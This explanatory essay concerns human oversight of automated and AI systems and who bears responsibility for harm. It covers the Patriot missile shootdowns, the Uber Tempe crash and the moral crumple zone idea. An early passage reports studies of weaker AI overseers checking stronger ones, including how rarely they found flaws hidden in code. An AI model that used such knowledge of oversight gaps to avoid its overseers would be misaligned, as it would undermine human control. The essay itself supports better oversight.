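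In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to verify factual claims written by AI. They also had an AI system rate the claims and give its confidence. Using the AI's rating when its confidence was high, and the person's otherwise, gave better results than using either alone.

People were more accurate with an AI assistant, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at judging when to trust it if it showed only the search results and evidence it had found. This fits the maze experiment, since evidence lets people check a claim for themselves.

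The method works best when reliable evidence exists and the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. As with the student tests, a person would never see a mistake the AI made confidently. The researchers could score the results because they had established the right answers by other means, but for the hardest work, where people would need the most help, the right answers may be unknown.

It is also uncertain how well such methods will work as AI systems improve. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this with games in which a weaker AI model tried to oversee a much stronger one. At one gap in ability, the overseer succeeded in about 52% of debates but only about 10% of attempts to find a flaw hidden in code. The games had no human overseers and greatly simplified the real task, so these percentages don't predict how often real oversight would succeed. But they suggest that oversight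 can succeed much more often in one kind of task than in another, even when the gap in ability is the same.

Debate could help with judgment calls in a different way. If one agent had argued for measuring yield per hectare and another for yield per unit of cost, their disagreement would have shown the analyst that the choice depended on whether the cooperative was shorter of land or money. There would still have been no right answer for the analyst to find, but the analyst could have asked the board which was scarcer.

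## Who is responsible when the overseer could not have prevented the harm?

An organisation that puts someone in charge of a machine usually expects that person to answer for what the machine does. This seems fair if the person could have stopped the harm. But people may also blame an overseer who had only a misleading display and a few seconds to act.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Elish gave this problem its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can protect a machine in a similar way. When an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame even though they had little control, and the technology keeps its good reputation.

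Elish builds the idea on Three Mile Island and Air France 447. The operators at Three Mile Island did make mistakes, and within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". But the trouble began with a clogged pipe that had caused problems for weeks while managers kept the reactor running. After the Air France crash, American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew ice could block that model's airspeed probes and had begun replacing them, but Flight 447 still had the old ones. CNN mentioned Airbus's knowledge of the problem and the replacements only later in its story.

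Aviation rules encourage this pattern. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does so and the aircraft still crashes, the autopilot has officially worked, so only the pilot can have failed. US regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even though automation now does most of the flying.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it had not. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the fault, and that the public heard about it nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had blamed the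 manufacturer.

These few cases, which Elish examines partly through press coverage, cannot show how common moral crumple zones are. An experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), gives the idea some support. Participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian while one driver steered and a second could override. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a person and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. But the people in these stories could have prevented the death, so the experiment did not test whether the public also blames a powerless overseer.

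### The Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's main role was to intercept ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what the battery's crew saw. A symbol on their radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time. They fired, as the rules of engagement allowed.

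The British board of inquiry found several things wrong before that minute began:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
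- The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system.

The second shootdown followed an attempt to give people more control. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing, but left the system in automatic mode. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who has worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, radar interference produced a false missile track in early April, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired as soon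 as it was ready. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. The electronic identification system worked very poorly, as training exercises had already shown. Air defence units did not share enough information. Patriot's software, displays and procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged.

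That ratio makes even a very reliable system dangerous. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose they did so two million times, and the system mistook one aircraft in a million for a missile:

false targets: 2,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2

real missiles: 9

share of targets that are friendly aircraft: 2 ÷ 11 = about 18%

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew could therefore have excellent reasons to trust the system in general and still face a nearly one-in-five chance that a particular target was friendly.

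The US investigation of the Tornado shootdown found no negligence by the crew, and no one was charged or disciplined (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The dead pilot's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the soldiers responsible either (Ricks, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004).

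### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), on which the table is based.

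| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The car recognised an imminent collision but held back from braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
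| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier movements, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

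The operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed, through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and too little protection against automation complacency.

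Uber had removed two safeguards. It had stopped assigning a second operator to each car, and it switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber also filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

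Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

### What each overseer lacked

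One can judge whether the overseers in these cases could have prevented the harm by asking whether they had the information, time, skill and authority to act.

| | Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado | Uber operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Missing: the symbol was wrong, and they had little else to check it against | Available through the windscreen, but the car gave no useful warning |
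| **Time** | About a minute, with poor communications | Enough for someone watching the road, but not for someone waiting for the alert |
| **Skill** | Partly missing: their training had not focused on false alarms | Present: she had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times |
| **Authority** | They could hold fire, but their training discouraged it | She could brake or steer at any moment |

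The Patriot crew mainly lacked information that other people could have provided. Commanders could have waited for the communications equipment before letting the battery operate alone, and made sure it had the missing codes. Engineers could have narrowed the missile criteria to the weapons Iraq was likely to have. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios and better classification software among the later improvements, so at least some of these problems were fixable. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military cases, traces the Patriot failures further back, to a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors.

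The crew's training was the Army's responsibility too. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot's manufacturer has described the system as having a human override. But Hawley, quoted in Breaking Defense, calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". The override had little value if the crew had not learned when to use it. In 1992, Hawley had urged caution about automatic mode, without success. After the shootdowns, a team from the Army's research laboratory recommended more effective operator control and a reassessment of how much expertise crews needed, according to the Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*.

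In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director had the authority to give orders but either did not know or did not remember what this order would do. A warning on the display that "ready" meant "fire", or a separate command to launch, could have supplied the missing information.

The Uber operator is harder to excuse. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, or 65 feet a second. On that road, full braking would have slowed it by about 29.6 feet a second every second:

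stopping distance: 65² ÷ (2 × 29.6) = about 71 feet

time to cover that distance at full speed: 71 ÷ 65 = about 1.1 seconds

With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the operator needed to notice Herzberg about 2.6 seconds before impact. Herzberg appears in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at night found visibility considerably better than the video suggests. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

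The operator had therefore accepted a duty that she could have performed at that moment, and she neglected it. She had also placed the phone in the console before the drive began, so the boredom of a long watch does not fully explain her distraction. The term "moral crumple zone" describes her less well than it describes the Patriot crews.

But the four questions leave out attention. Faas and colleagues include the ability to stay focused on the task among the conditions for effective oversight. An operator might be able to brake at any given moment and still be unlikely to watch properly through a whole shift, night after night, on the same loop. Uber could have foreseen this, since it had a camera pointing at its operators and knew that each of them worked alone. After the crash, it restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's braking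 system on. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

The operator's fault does not reduce Uber's. If two people each leave a gate open and a child wanders through both, neither is less to blame because the other was also careless. Prosecutors may have had good legal reasons to charge only the operator, because a crime by a company can be harder to prove. But the only criminal conviction went to the person with the least influence over the test programme.

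### The case for naming one person

The Tornado shootdown shows the opposite danger, because two men died and nobody faced any penalty. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, accurately told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin, 2004). When dozens of people each contribute a little to a disaster, each can truthfully say that others mattered more. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in 1996.

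Some professions avoid this problem by naming the responsible person in advance. An airline captain is responsible for the flight whatever the autopilot does. Everyone then knows who must act when something looks wrong, and the captain has a strong reason to check for problems and a reason to refuse a dangerous flight. A captain who accepts the job, with its pay and status, accepts these duties as well. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine cannot answer to society in the same way.

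On this view, the Uber operator has little reason to object to being held responsible. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. If the human tendency to get bored excused her, it would also excuse every night guard and lorry driver.

The argument is convincing for duties that a person can perform, such as putting away a phone. It is much weaker for duties that depend on someone else, because accepting a job does not give a person the means to do it. A captain can refuse to take off with a faulty instrument, but a Patriot crew in a war zone could hardly refuse to operate until their radios arrived.

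Naming a junior person as responsible can also take pressure off the people best placed to prevent the next accident. If a company expects its operators to take the blame, it will see a second operator as an extra salary rather than as protection against a criminal charge. The argument for naming a person could equally support naming the manager who decided that one operator was enough.

### Matching accountability to control

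Gudela Grote, a psychologist who studies work and technology, wants organisations to align accountability with control. Someone who must answer for an outcome should be able to influence it, and needs to understand and predict the system well enough to do so. Grote draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which a person must explain and justify their conduct to others, who can question and judge it and may impose consequences.

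An organisation can correct a mismatch between control and responsibility by changing either one. It could give the Patriot crew better information and training, so that they could reasonably answer for their decision, or it could shift responsibility to the commanders who sent the battery out without that information and training. It should not merely tell the crew to be careful while leaving their control unchanged.

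Grote applies the same principle to people other than the operator. A hospital that orders an AI system may be accountable for supplying good training data, but it may not understand the technology well enough to know what makes the data good. The developers understand the technology but may not realise how hard it is to collect reliable diagnoses. Each can assume the other has dealt with the problem. Applying the principle would mean making someone accountable for checking the data and giving them the expertise to do it.

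Matching responsibility strictly to control could reward neglect. A company that never tests its system can claim that it did not understand the danger, and an operator who is looking at a phone has no control over the car. People therefore need to answer for control they gave up or failed to obtain, as well as for control they had. Similarly, under the tracing condition for meaningful human control, a drunk driver is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

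When an opaque AI system causes harm, whoever decided to use it, where to use it and what it could do without approval can answer for having taken the risk, even if they could not have foreseen the exact failure. It may be impossible for anyone to predict a particular output of such a system, so matching accountability to control over that output would leave nobody accountable.

### What to settle before deployment

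These arguments favour assigning responsibility before a system goes into use, while people can still change the overseer's job. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight of a military system are largely fixed once it is deployed. It therefore recommends certifying the design before the government awards a contract. The same reasoning applies to Uber, whose operator could not have switched Volvo's emergency braking back on while the test software was controlling the car.

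A fair assignment of responsibility would begin with a list of the failures the overseer is supposed to stop. For each one, the organisation would record where the overseer's information comes from, how long they have to act, what training they need and what they may do without permission. It would also name the person who must provide each of these. Green's proposal that institutions justify human oversight with evidence before using a system would produce much of this record.

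The organisation would then test whether overseers can do the job under normal working conditions, including late in a shift. Suppose Uber had staged 100 harmless emergencies on a closed track, over many shifts of normal length, and its operators had braked in time in 70 of them. Uber could not have treated the operator as a reliable safeguard. A named manager would have had to add protection, stop the road tests or answer for accepting the remaining risk. The operators would still answer for watching television, but not for lapses the trial had shown to be normal.

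The assignment would also need updating when the job changed. Removing the second operator should have required a new trial and a new signature, because it changed what the remaining operator had to do. Overseers would need the right to stop work without penalty if something on the list, such as a radio or a set of codes, was missing. Otherwise they would be accepting responsibility for other people's omissions.

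No list will include every failure, and some accidents will happen even though everyone did their job reasonably well. Punishing anyone may then be unfair, but the victims still need an explanation and compensation. The organisation that chose to use the system can agree beforehand to provide both, so that victims or their families do not have to prove which employee was to blame.
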